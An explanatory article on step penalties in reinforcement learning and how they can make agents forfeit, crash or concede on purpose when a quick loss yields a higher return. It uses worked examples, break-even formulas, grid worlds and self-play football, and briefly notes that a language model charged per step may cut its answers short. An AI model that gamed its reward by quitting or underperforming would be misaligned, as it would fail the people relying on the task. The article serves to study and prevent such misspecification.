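# Step penalties in reinforcement learning and the incentive to lose quickly

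## Why designers charge an agent for every step

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the program receives after each action, and a designer sets the rules for calculating it. Many designers subtract a small fixed amount at every time step, called a *step penalty*, so that the program learns to finish its task sooner. This works well as long as the only way to finish is to succeed. If the task can also end in failure, the penalty can give a quick failure a higher total reward than carrying on, and the program then learns to crash, quit or let its opponent win.

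### The vocabulary, in one small maze

A robot stands in a corridor one square wide that loops around a solid block. The loop has sixteen squares, one of which is the exit. The robot can reach the exit in six moves going clockwise or ten going anticlockwise.

Textbooks such as Sutton and Barto's, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define the standard terms. The *agent* is the part that learns and decides, here the robot's controller, and everything else is its *environment*. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the *state* (which square the robot is on) and picks an *action* (clockwise or anticlockwise). One step later, it receives a *reward* and enters a new state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. For example, "always go clockwise" and "toss a coin on every square" are both policies.

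An *episode* is one run of the task, from a start state until it ends. The state that ends it is a *terminal state*, after which the agent receives no further reward or penalty. The agent receives a *terminal reward* at the end of the episode, W for a win or minus L for a loss. The next episode starts afresh, however the last one finished. A *time limit* is a cut-off that the designer imposes from outside. If a supervisor switches the robot off after a hundred moves, the run stops before the robot has either escaped or failed to escape.

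The agent's aim is to maximise its expected *return*, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the number of the last step. Often the designer also applies a *discount factor*, a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, so that the return becomes R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the sixth step counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

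The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onward under a given policy. The value of a terminal state is always zero, because no rewards come after it. Most learning algorithms keep running estimates of these values, and many update them before the episode ends. They add the reward just received to the current estimate for the next state, which stands in for the rewards not yet seen. This is called *bootstrapping*.

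### What the charge is for

Suppose the designer gives a robot in a maze a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. A robot that leaves in six moves has a return of 1, and so does one that wanders for hours before it happens to reach the exit. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes this case as an exercise in which the robot shows no improvement at escaping and the student has to explain why. The designer wants the robot to escape quickly, but the reward doesn't depend on how long it takes.

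A discount factor is one way to make the agent prefer the shorter escape. At γ = 0.9, the six-move escape is worth 0.59 and the ten-move escape about 0.39, so the two no longer tie. The other common way is *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for what happens along the way to the reward for the outcome. Sutton and Barto are wary of rewarding intermediate achievements. They point out that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture pieces and lose the game. They advise designers to reward only what they want achieved and to keep their ideas about how to achieve it out of the reward.

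A step penalty is a fixed negative reward, written c, that the agent receives at every time step whatever it does. It looks like about the most harmless kind of shaping, because it doesn't favor any particular way of playing. Sutton and Barto give −1 per step until escape as the usual reward for a maze. Course slides by Tanimoto at the University of Washington, adapted from a Berkeley course, describe the same thing as a small "living" reward that can be negative.

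Now set c = −1 in the corridor and let the exit itself be worth nothing. The clockwise route returns −6 and the anticlockwise route −10. A robot that goes clockwise but doubles back for one square on the way needs eight moves and gets −8. More generally, an episode of T steps that ends at the exit has the return

G = cT + W

There is only one exit, so W is the same for every route and returns differ only in the term cT. Since c is negative, a route with fewer steps always has a higher return, and the shortest path has the highest. This holds for any negative c and any W. Discounting doesn't change the ranking either, as long as W is not negative, because a longer route incurs more penalties and its W is discounted more heavily.

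A step penalty also makes values easy to interpret. With c = −1 and W = 0, the value of each square under the best policy is minus the number of moves left. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, each stroke gives a reward of −1, so the value of a ball's position is minus the number of strokes left in the hole.

The first purpose of a step penalty is to break ties between fast and slow solutions. It also discourages dithering. Under the old reward, the robot lost nothing by stepping forward and back again. Now each such pair of moves lowers its return by 2, and the return of a policy that never leaves the corridor falls without limit. This matters a good deal in tasks where an agent can wander for ever. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes an agent that guides Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, through the search for a proof. The agent receives a penalty of 1 per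 proof step, plus some further penalties for slow or heavily branching lines of search. Loops and diverging paths accumulate large negative totals, so the step penalty encourages the agent to finish a proof as well as to keep it short.

Third, a step penalty gives the agent feedback before its first success. A robot that gets a reward only at the exit learns nothing until it gets there by chance. Its value estimates all stay at zero, so no action looks better than another and it can only explore at random.

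With a step penalty, the robot starts learning from its first move. Suppose all its estimates start at zero and it goes clockwise from its start square. It receives −1 and lowers its estimate for that action to, say, −0.5. The next time it is on that square, the anticlockwise move still has an estimate of zero, so it tries that one. It keeps favouring actions it hasn't tried, which leads it towards squares it hasn't seen. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) explain the effect this way in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, and their experiments also favour penalising steps over rewarding only the goal. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) gives a similar account of MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal, every transition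 gives the agent a learning signal, and finding the goal is no longer the bottleneck.

### Step penalties in use

*Pistonball* is an environment in PettingZoo, a public library of multi-agent tasks. Twenty pistons stand in a row under a ball. Each piston is an agent, and together they have to roll the ball to the left wall by moving up and down. The environment rewards progress in proportion to the distance the ball covers, with a total of 100 for the whole trip to the wall. Each piston also receives a time penalty, −0.1 per step by default.

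The game ends when the ball reaches the wall, or after 125 steps if it hasn't. A team that gets the ball there on step 50 finishes with 95.1 points per piston, and a team that takes 100 steps finishes with 90.1. These totals include 49 and 99 charges because the code waives the penalty on the step when the ball reaches the wall. Environments differ on whether they charge for the last step, so it is worth checking before calculating totals. If the ball never moves, each piston finishes with −12.5. The charge is small compared with the progress reward, and it works as intended because faster successful teams score higher than slower ones.

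Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a much bigger system with a simpler reward. It searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, by applying small programs called tactics. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give it only one reward, −1 for each tactic, to encourage the shortest proof. An episode ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

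The value of a position is then minus the number of tactics still needed, much as in the golf example. When a proof splits into several independent parts, the system counts only the longest one instead of adding them all up. This encourages the agent to divide a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

A time penalty can vary from step to step. In *Learning to Learn in Simulation*, Teng and Iannucci (2019) trained an agent to fly a simulated drone around an object and collect images for training a detector to recognise it. Some of the drone's actions take longer than others, so they penalised the agent for the seconds each action took. They noted that if an episode has a fixed length of, say, 200 actions, the agent can save time by choosing quick actions over useful ones. They therefore ended the episode with a win once the detector was accurate enough or had improved enough, and rewarded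 the win well above a typical step. They argued that if the reward for winning is large enough, the agent will always pursue the win and treat saving time as a secondary goal.

Designers generally add step penalties in the hope that the agent will finish its task sooner. Little in these three settings would undermine that hope, because none of them has a losing state. A team of pistons can be slow and a prover can get stuck, but neither can end its episode by failing.

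### A second exit

The corridor now has a shaft in the floor, two squares anticlockwise from the start. A robot that steps into it breaks, and the episode ends. The exit is still six moves clockwise from the start, but it now gives a terminal reward of W, while the shaft gives minus L.

The maze commonly used to introduce students to the subject has this arrangement. In *Sequential decisions under uncertainty*, lecture notes from the Czech Technical University in Prague, Svoboda (2022) presents a grid of three rows and four columns with a treasure worth +1, a danger worth −1 and a penalty of 0.04 on every other square to make the robot hurry to the goal. Svoboda suggests thinking of the danger as a chasm. Slides from the University of Illinois use a diamond and a fire instead, and reaching either one ends the game.

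Working systems also have a way for an episode to end without success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Level Character Control* (2020) trains a game character to reach a collectible item. The character receives +1 for reaching it, −0.0005 per time step, and −1 for leaving the training area, which ends the episode. Any robot that can fall over and any game that a player can lose also has this second kind of ending.

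A step penalty adds the same negative constant, c, to every reward. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change which actions are best, because it shifts the value of every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), which is −10 for c = −1 and γ = 0.9. In a task with episodes, the agent's actions determine how many times the penalty applies. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and always yields a reward of zero, which is better for the agent than continuing to receive −1 at each step. A step penalty therefore influences the agent's behavior only through how soon the episode ends.

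The charge stops at any terminal state, and the shaft is a terminal state just as the exit is. A robot that walks out is charged for six steps, while one that drops down the shaft is charged for two. It avoids four charges whether or not it gets out alive, so a penalty meant to reward quick success rewards any quick ending. Only the terminal rewards distinguish the exit from the shaft, and the difference between them may not be large enough to outweigh the four charges saved. The break-even penalty is the charge per step at which the two choices come out equal. Above it, the best policy under the designer's reward is to walk into the shaft. This is *forfeiting*, which means ending the episode by an avoidable failure, loss or concession because the remaining steps would lower the return more than the failure does. Better training doesn't fix this, because a better learner finds the shaft more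 reliably. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a language model charged for each step may likewise break off its answer early instead of solving the problem.

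## Working out when a quick loss pays

In the corridor example, the exit is worth W = 1 and the shaft is worth −L = −1. From here on, c is the size of the step penalty, so an agent with c = 0.01 receives −0.01 at each step. A robot that walks out in six moves has a return of 1 − 6c, and one that drops down the shaft in two has a return of −1 − 2c. At c = 0.1 the returns are 0.4 and −1.2, so the robot should walk out. At c = 1 they are −5 and −3, so it should jump. The two returns are equal at c = 0.5, the break-even penalty for this corridor.

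### The break-even penalty

Most tasks involve some chance of failing honestly. Suppose an agent that plays on wins with probability p and needs T more steps on average, counting the runs it wins and the runs it loses. Its expected return is

pW − (1 − p)L − cT

If it forfeits instead, and needs t steps to do so, its return is

−L − ct

Forfeiting pays when the second expression is larger than the first. Adding L to both and collecting the step penalties on one side gives c(T − t) > p(W + L). The break-even penalty is therefore

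c* = p(W + L) / (T − t)

provided that T is larger than t. If forfeiting takes as long as playing on, the step penalty gives no reason to forfeit.

The top of the fraction is what the agent gives up by forfeiting, a chance p of getting W instead of −L, and the bottom is the number of steps it saves. W and L appear only as a sum, so adding 1 to either the reward for winning or the punishment for losing moves the break-even point by the same amount.

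A warehouse robot carries a crate across a floor and receives a reward of 1 for delivering it and −1 for dropping it. It delivers 60% of its crates, a run takes 200 steps on average, and it can drop the crate within 5 steps. The break-even penalty is 0.6 × 2 / 195, or about 0.006 per step.

A penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 2 over 200 steps, which is the whole difference in reward between a delivery and a drop. A designer could easily pick this value because it looks small next to rewards of 1. With that penalty, playing on returns 0.6 − 0.4 − 2 = −1.8, while dropping the crate straight away returns −1 − 0.05 = −1.05. At c = 0.005, playing on returns −0.8 and dropping the crate straight away returns −1.025, so playing on is the better choice.

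The values of p and T depend on how well the agent plays. The best policy doesn't forfeit if any way of continuing to play beats forfeiting, so a skilled robot's figures determine whether the best policy forfeits. But a learner can only compare what it can currently do. A beginner that delivers 5% of its crates and takes 300 steps has a break-even penalty of 0.1 / 295, or about 0.0003. A penalty of 0.005 is therefore safe for the skilled robot but about fifteen times too high for the beginner.

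The comparison also changes during an episode, so a designer who checks only the start state can miss an incentive to lose quickly. Penalties already incurred don't affect the comparison, because they are the same whatever the robot does next. Suppose the crate slips in the robot's grip with 150 steps to go, and its chance of delivering falls to 0.2. The break-even penalty from that point is 0.4 / 145, or about 0.003. At c = 0.005 the robot now has a higher expected return if it lets go (−1.025) than if it carries on (−1.35), although it was right to set out.

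If p is zero, the break-even penalty is also zero. An agent that is certain to lose gets −L whenever the loss comes, so its options differ only in the number of steps, and any positive c gives it a reason to lose quickly. Raising L doesn't change this, because the agent can't avoid the loss. This does little harm if the position is hopeless. But a learner that has never won has seen no evidence that winning is possible, and its value estimates may well look like those of an agent that can't win.

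### What discounting changes

Discounting makes a distant loss smaller, which gives a doomed agent a reason to put it off. The step penalty pulls the other way. To see which is stronger, take an immediate loss to arrive at once, at full size and without a step penalty. An agent that holds out for n steps first incurs c on each of them, and then the loss, which has shrunk by a factor of γⁿ. Written as costs, so that smaller is better, the options are

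lose now: L

lose after n steps: c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿL

The sum in brackets equals (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so the cost of holding out is

(1 − γⁿ) × c/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × L

The weights 1 − γⁿ and γⁿ add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of c/(1 − γ) and L, and it lies between them if they differ. If L is below c/(1 − γ), the total penalty for holding out is greater than L and the agent should lose now. If L is above c/(1 − γ), the total penalty for holding out is less than L. The delay n changes the size of the difference but not which option is better.

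The quantity c/(1 − γ) is the total discounted penalty if the agent incurs the step penalty c forever. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) gives the same formula for the return when every reward equals a constant. An agent that is bound to lose is in effect comparing the loss with this total.

With c = 0.01 the threshold is 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999. This change of γ can reverse the agent's behaviour even though the game and its rewards stay the same, and many people would regard it as a technical adjustment. If L = 5, losing at once gives a return of −5. For an agent that can hold out for 100 steps before it loses, holding out gives about −2.5 at γ = 0.99, so the agent delays the loss as long as it can. At γ = 0.999 holding out gives about −5.5, so the agent does better to lose at once.

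If the environment also applies the step penalty to the losing move, the threshold falls by c, to γc/(1 − γ). For c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.99 instead of 1.

An L above c/(1 − γ) makes forfeiting worse than playing on, whether or not the agent still has a chance of winning, provided that no ending is worse than −L and the step penalty is the only other negative reward.

- If the episode ends after n steps, the cost is at most the weighted average above. Since c/(1 − γ) is below L, that average is below L too. A win or any other positive reward on the way only lowers the cost further.
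- If the episode never ends, the cost is at most c/(1 − γ), which is again below L.
- If chance decides which of these happens, the expected cost is an average of costs that are all below L, so it is below L as well.

Every continuation is therefore better than an immediate loss, but the agent won't necessarily try hard to win. If it can't win, it will drag the episode out, because each extra step postpones a loss that is worse than the waiting.

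Nor does an L below the threshold mean that the agent will forfeit, since a decent chance of winning can still make playing on worthwhile. If playing on takes exactly T steps and ends in a win with probability p, it beats an immediate loss as long as c is below

c* = (1 − γ) × [L + γᵀ(pW − (1 − p)L)] / (1 − γᵀ)

For p = 0, this reduces to (1 − γ)L, the earlier threshold solved for c. As γ approaches 1, it approaches p(W + L)/T, the undiscounted formula with t = 0.

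Suppose the warehouse robot takes exactly 200 steps whenever it tries to carry the crate, but can instead drop it immediately. The break-even penalty is 0.006 without discounting, about 0.0064 at γ = 0.999 and about 0.012 at γ = 0.99. A penalty of 0.01 therefore makes the robot drop the crate in the first two cases and carry it in the third. These formulas should use the learning algorithm's γ, even if the training log shows undiscounted totals.

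The threshold c/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so without discounting every finite L is below it. This agrees with the earlier result for p = 0.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant k to every reward (a step penalty of c is the case k = −c) changes the return of an episode with T rewards by kT, or by k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) with discount factor γ. If every episode has the same length, this change is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best.

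In a quiz of ten questions with a point for each right answer, one contestant scores 7 and another scores 4. If the quizmaster takes off a point for every question asked, their scores become −3 and −6, and the first contestant still wins by 3.

Now suppose the quiz ends at the first wrong answer and a right answer earns half a point. A contestant who gets all ten right scores 5, and one who gets the first question wrong scores 0. Subtracting a point for every question asked changes these scores to −5 and −1, so getting the first question wrong now gives the better score, even though the deduction per question is the same for everybody. Adding a positive constant at each step has the opposite effect. It rewards whatever keeps the episode going, so a robot that earns a little for every step in the corridor may never leave.

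A designer could add a constant k to every reward in an episodic task without changing the best policy if the terminal state also yielded k at every step forever. Every run's return would then rise by k/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, however early the run finished.

This gives another way to look at the threshold. If a task has a step penalty of c, adding c to every reward, including the zeros that follow the end, leaves the best policy unchanged. Steps then carry no penalty, and reaching any terminal state brings a stream of rewards worth c/(1 − γ). For a discounted agent, the step penalty therefore acts like a bonus of that size for ending the episode, however it ends. A loss is then worth c/(1 − γ) − L, and if that is positive, a doomed agent should lose as soon as possible.

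Adding a constant to the reward at each step is therefore riskier than potential-based shaping, which adds γ times the next state's potential minus the current state's potential and leaves the best policy unchanged.

### The grid world with a bad exit

The best-known worked example comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It uses the same three-by-four grid as Svoboda's notes, with a wall in the second square of the middle row. The agent starts at the bottom left. The good exit, worth +1, is at the top right, and the bad exit, worth −1, is directly below it. The bottom right corner, below the bad exit, is an ordinary square.

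The agent's move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and to the left or right of it with probability 0.1 each. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Russell and Norvig use no discounting here, and they vary the reward for each ordinary square while keeping the exit rewards fixed.

Solving the grid's equations again confirms two of the book's four non-zero thresholds, −0.0221 and −0.0850. The other two come out at −0.4526, where the book has −0.4278, and −1.6497, where it has −1.6284.

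| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk near the bad exit, even if that means walking into a wall many times |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round the wall to stay clear of the bad exit, but accept a small risk on some squares |
| −0.4526 to −0.0850 (book: −0.4278 to −0.0850) | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
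| Below −1.6497 (book: below −1.6284) | Take the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |

The table omits six policies, which the book sets as an exercise, but it shows two effects of a step penalty. At a moderate penalty, the agent still heads for the good exit but takes more risks, so it loses by accident more often. It tries to lose only at higher penalties.

The change from careful to careless can hinge on quite a small difference. In R code for the same grid, Hahsler, in *MDP*, calculates the value of each action at −0.04 per step. On the third square of the bottom row, the long way round is worth 0.651 and the shortcut past the bad exit 0.633. (Hahsler's code doesn't charge for the move into an exit, which raises every value by 0.04 over the book's. The best policy is the same, since every finished episode has exactly one last move.)

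Forfeiting begins well before the last row of the table. Consider the bottom right corner, just under the bad exit. Let V be the value of this corner and N the value of the square to its left. Leaving out the step reward, which is the same for both moves, the choices are worth

up, into the bad exit: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1N + 0.1V

left, towards the good exit: 0.8N + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1V

The second minus the first is 0.7N + 0.7, so the agent should go left as long as N is above −1. Once N drops below −1, the next square on the way to the good exit is worth less than the bad exit, and the agent should walk into the bad exit. At −0.04 per step, N is 0.611, well above −1. N falls to −1 when the step reward is about −0.4526.

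So the best policy already includes a deliberate loss when the step penalty is little more than a quarter of that in the book's most extreme case. An agent that starts in the opposite corner seldom reaches this square under a sensible policy, so someone watching it train could easily miss the behaviour. From the start square, the best policy heads for the bad exit once the step reward falls below about −1.564. The last square to change is the one immediately left of the bad exit, at −1.6497.

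The break-even formula approximates these figures. An agent in the bottom right corner is one move from the bad exit and four from the good one, so the break-even penalty would be 2/3 if moves never went wrong. From the start square, the bad exit is four moves away and the good one is five, which gives a penalty of 2. The true values are lower because an agent heading for the good exit sometimes slips, which adds moves and may land it in the bad exit anyway.

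Gao (2021) repeats the book's last threshold in the teaching material *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, and has the agent on the square beside the bad exit still head for the good exit at every harsher penalty. That is correct only down to −1.6497. At −2 per step, entering the bad exit from that square returns about −3.57, while moving towards the good exit returns about −3.84 even if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

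The break-even penalty differs from state to state within a task. The usual penalty of 0.04 is safe in this grid because it is less than a tenth of the lowest break-even penalty.

### A theorem about ideal agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general result of the same kind. They study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that could cope with any computable environment but that no computer could run. They also study AIμ, a simpler ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works from the start and always picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

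In their model, an agent dies when the environment stops sending it observations and rewards. The probabilities of all the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability of dying at that step. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave and in which every reward is zero. The model doesn't need to specify that zero separately, because it follows from a dead agent receiving nothing.

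If one of AIμ's available actions leads to certain, immediate death, that action has a value of zero.

- If all rewards are zero or positive, and at least one action has a value other than zero, that other action must be worth more than zero. AIμ will not choose death.
- If all rewards are negative, every action that might leave the agent alive is worth less than zero. AIμ will choose death.

An agent with rewards between 0 and 1 can therefore become suicidal if a designer subtracts enough from each reward to make them all negative. Martin and colleagues note that this is odd, because shifting all rewards by a constant normally doesn't change an agent's choices in their framework. It does here because the shift no longer applies once the agent dies. The effect disappears if the designer adds an explicit death state to the model and shifts its reward along with the others.

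This is the case L = 0, where ending the episode carries no penalty. The threshold c/(1 − γ) is positive for any step penalty c, so L is always below it.

The theorem assumes that all rewards have the same sign, which isn't true of most tasks with step penalties. A robot that gets −0.01 per step and +1 at the exit has rewards of both signs, and so does any game with step penalties and a prize for winning. In these tasks, the sign of the rewards doesn't determine whether a quick loss is better, so we have to work out p, T, W and L. The theorem also doesn't apply when there is a terminal penalty for losing, because death is then no longer worth zero. And the proofs concern an action that is certain to kill the agent, whereas real agents often can only choose between more and less risky actions.

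The theorem also doesn't predict how trained systems will behave. AIμ can calculate the effect of the deadly action without having tried it. A trained agent has to come across a quick ending during exploration and learn its value, and its estimates may be too high or too low. Martin and colleagues say that it would be naive to expect all agents to fit their sketch, and that computable agents may behave differently.

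Their results on learning carry over even less well. They show that AIXI grows more certain that its course of action is safe the longer it survives, even if the true risk never falls, because it only has experience of surviving. By contrast, when an agent in ordinary episodic training loses, the loss goes into its data and a new episode starts. It may lose thousands of times, which gives it ample opportunity to learn that losing quickly brings only a small total penalty.

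## Games with an opponent: when conceding a point pays

In a game against an opponent, losing quickly is usually easy. A table tennis robot only has to leave the ball alone. Suppose that in a rally game the winner of the point gets 1, the loser gets −1, and the episode ends. The two players are equally good, their rallies last 150 steps on average, and each player receives a penalty of 0.01 per step. Either can lose the point in 5 steps by letting the ball go past.

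play on: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) − 150 × 0.01 = −1.5

concede: −1 − 5 × 0.01 = −1.05

So the agent should concede. By the general formula, the break-even penalty is 0.5 × 2 / 145 = 1/145, or about 0.0069. At c = 0.005, playing on returns −0.75 and conceding returns −1.025, so the agent should play on instead.

As with the warehouse robot, discounting can change whether the agent should concede. Suppose a rally always takes 150 steps and c = 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the agent should play on, because its discounted return is about −0.78 if it plays on and −1.00 if it concedes. At γ = 0.999, the returns are about −1.39 and −1.04, so it should concede.

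In the warehouse example, the break-even penalty rose as the robot got better at delivering crates. It doesn't necessarily rise in *self-play*, where an agent trains against copies of itself, often including older ones. The agent's chance of winning stays near one half because its opponent improves too. Better players may also return more balls, which makes rallies longer. If the average rally grows from 150 steps to 400, the break-even penalty falls to 1/395, or about 0.0025. A penalty of 0.005 could then be safe early in training but too high later.

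### Longer matches, draws and restarts

The result depends a lot on what ends the episode. The table shows results under different rules, with the same equally matched players, 150-step rallies and 5-step concession.

| Rules | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| The first point ends the episode | 0.0069 |
| The episode lasts for five points, worth ±1 each | 0.0069 |
| First to three points, worth ±1 each | 0.0050 |
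| First to three points, with ±1 for the match only | 0.0017 |
| The same match, with the agent trailing 0–2 | 0.00097 |
| One point, but half the rallies reach a 400-step limit and count as draws worth 0 | 0.0037 |
| The same, with a draw worth −1 | 0.0019 |
| The episode has a fixed number of steps and play restarts after each point | None |

When a match has a fixed number of points, each concession gives up one point on average and saves 145 steps, just as in the single rally. In a match to three points, conceding every point also reduces the number of rallies, from an average of 4.125 between equal players to three.

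The break-even penalty is much lower if only the match result counts, because the reward at stake is the same as in a single rally but an even match takes about 619 steps. An agent that trails 0–2 has to win three rallies in a row, which it does one time in eight. At 2–2 the next rally decides the match, so the break-even penalty is again 0.0069. With a penalty of 0.0015, the best policy tries to win from the start, gives up at 0–2 and keeps trying at 2–2.

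To allow for draws, let d be the probability of a draw and D its reward. The break-even penalty becomes

c* = [p(W + L) + d(D + L)] / (T − t)

For equal players with W = L = 1 and D = 0, the numerator is 1 whatever the chance of a draw, so draws lower the break-even penalty here only because they take a long time. For a weak agent, draws can raise it. An agent that can't win but can always hold out for a draw at 400 steps has a break-even penalty of 1/395 instead of zero.

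*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses rules of this sort for matches between small walking robots. The first goal wins, and a match without a goal after 50 seconds is a tie. Suppose a designer scored a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and subtracted a fixed penalty for each second. Conceding in 5 seconds would shorten a match by at most 45 seconds, so the break-even penalty for equal players would be at least 1/45, or about 0.022 per second.

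Conceding doesn't save any steps if play restarts after a goal and the episode has a fixed length. In *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), a full game lasts 3,000 steps by default. A team gets +1 for each goal it scores and −1 for each it concedes, and there is no step penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.01 per step would subtract 30 from each team's total reward, whatever the score. Conceding would still lower a team's reward by 1, so no step penalty could make it worthwhile. A custom version that stopped at the first goal would restore the incentive to concede early.

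### Why a charge on both sides changes the game

Without a step penalty, the rally game is *zero-sum*, because one player gets 1 and the other gets −1, so their returns add up to zero. With a penalty of c per step on both players, their returns add up to −2cT after T steps, which is −3 for a 150-step rally at c = 0.01. A longer rally now lowers both players' returns, so the game is *general-sum*, meaning that their interests are no longer exactly opposed.

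None of this matters against a scripted opponent, because only one side is learning, but it can matter a lot in self-play. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a player at least a certain average result against any opponent. General-sum games don't offer this guarantee in general, and they can have several equilibria that favor different players.

Suppose each player decides before the rally whether to play on or concede. If both try to concede, the rally takes 5 steps and each is equally likely to lose it. The agent's returns at c = 0.01 are

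| | Opponent plays on | Opponent concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays on | −1.5 | 0.95 |
| Agent concedes | −1.05 | −0.05 |

Game theory calls this pattern the game of chicken. A player does best to concede to an opponent who plays on, and to play on against one who concedes. So neither "always concede" nor "always play on" is a stable result of self-play. Training might settle on one side conceding to the other, for example if the players can see which end of the table they are on. It might also go back and forth, or end in a mixture. At c = 0.005, playing on is better against both kinds of opponent, so "always play on" becomes stable even though the game still isn't zero-sum.

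*TiZero* (2023), which describes a system for learning team football, therefore states a stricter condition than this game needs when it calls zero-sum rewards "a basic requirement for self-play to succeed". The system gives small rewards during play, such as 0.0001 per step for having the ball, and balances them between the two teams.

A common way to balance rewards is to subtract the opponent's reward from the agent's own. The *RLGym PPO Guide*, written for people who train bots for the car-football video game Rocket League, includes a wrapper that does this. A setting, usually 1, scales the amount subtracted. If both players receive the same step penalty, −c, a setting of 1 gives −c − (−c) = 0, which would remove the incentive to concede but also any incentive to hurry. At a setting of 0.5, half the step penalty would remain.

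Discounting can reward speed while keeping the game zero-sum. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) uses a small grid version of football in which the scorer gets 100 and the opponent gets −100, with γ = 0.9 to make the players score quickly. After a five-step delay, a goal is worth about 59 to the scorer and −59 to the opponent.

### A model of two players who can give up

In the *war of attrition*, a standard model in game theory, two rivals both accumulate losses for as long as they stay in a contest, until one of them gives up. Applied to step penalties, the model describes how ideal players would behave, but trained agents may behave differently.

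Suppose play ends only when one side concedes. That side gets −1, the other gets 1, and both receive the step penalty c for as long as play lasts. An agent can concede now, for a return of −1 from here on, or wait one step and then concede. Waiting costs it c. If the opponent concedes during that step with probability λ, waiting also gives the agent a chance λ of getting 1 instead of −1, which is worth 2λ. The two options are equal when

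2λ = c, or λ = c/2

The agent should wait if the opponent concedes with a probability above c/2 per step, and concede at once if the probability is lower. In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each therefore concedes with a probability of c/2 per step.

At c = 0.01, each side has a 0.5% chance of conceding per step, and the contest lasts about 100 steps on average. Each player's penalties then total about 1, so its expected return is −1, the same as if it had conceded at the start. A smaller penalty doesn't improve this return because the contest lasts longer. At c = 0.001 it lasts about 1,000 steps, and the penalties still total about 1. The model also has lopsided equilibria in which one side never concedes and the other concedes immediately.

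A real rally can also end with an honest point. Let this happen with probability 1/150 per step, with either side equally likely to win it. An honest ending is worth 0 on average instead of −1, so waiting one step is worth an extra 1/150, and the condition becomes

λ = (c − 1/150) / 2

Below c = 1/150, neither player has a reason to concede, which agrees with the break-even formula for an agent that can concede immediately. At c = 0.01, each side concedes with a probability of about 0.0017 per step, and a third of rallies end in a concession. So if self-play goes wrong in this way, a designer may see agents that usually play properly but occasionally let the ball go. But a learning algorithm needn't find this equilibrium, and we can't tell from the model how often one would.

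### Who pays for time in Unity's football games

The game engine company Unity publishes ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents in simulated scenes. Its examples include SoccerTwos, a football game with two players on each side. Unity has changed how this game penalizes time, and the changes make a useful case study.

The first version, in Unity's *Soccer Twos Environment*, had a striker and a goalkeeper on each team, and a goal ended the episode for everyone. According to the documentation, a striker got +1 when its team scored, −0.1 when its team conceded and −0.001 at every step. The goalkeeper got +0.1 for a goal scored, −1 for a goal conceded and +0.001 at every step. A longer episode therefore reduced the striker's total reward, whichever team scored.

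With these numbers, a striker on one of two equal teams gives up 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 in expected reward by conceding, so conceding is worthwhile if it saves more than 550 steps. The code uses a smaller penalty of 1/3000 per step, and a comment in it lists the striker's punishment for conceding as −1, so a concession would have to save more than 3,000 steps. The goalkeeper also gains reward from a long game and loses reward when its team concedes, so a striker trying to score an own goal would have to get the ball past its own goalkeeper.

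Unity later gave all four players the same role, with +1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and a step penalty for everyone. The documentation and the code still disagreed about the size of the penalty, which was 0.001 in the documentation and 1/3000 in the code. Agents had a limit of 3,000 steps, so with the code's figure the penalty could never total more than 1, and equal teams had nothing to gain by conceding. A weaker team might have gained, however. A team that wins a fifth of its games and loses the rest averages −0.6 before the step penalty, so conceding lowers its score by only 0.4. With the code's penalty, it gains overall if conceding saves more than 1,200 steps.

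Unity's *StrikerVsGoalie and SoccerTwos env improvements* then changed the environment to subtract the time penalty only from the reward for scoring, though the penalty still accumulates at every step. A team that scores halfway to the time limit gets 0.5, and one that scores after a tenth of the time gets 0.9. The team that concedes gets −1 no matter when the goal is scored. Cohen, in *update soccer-2v1 reward function from test branch*, made the same change on a development branch.

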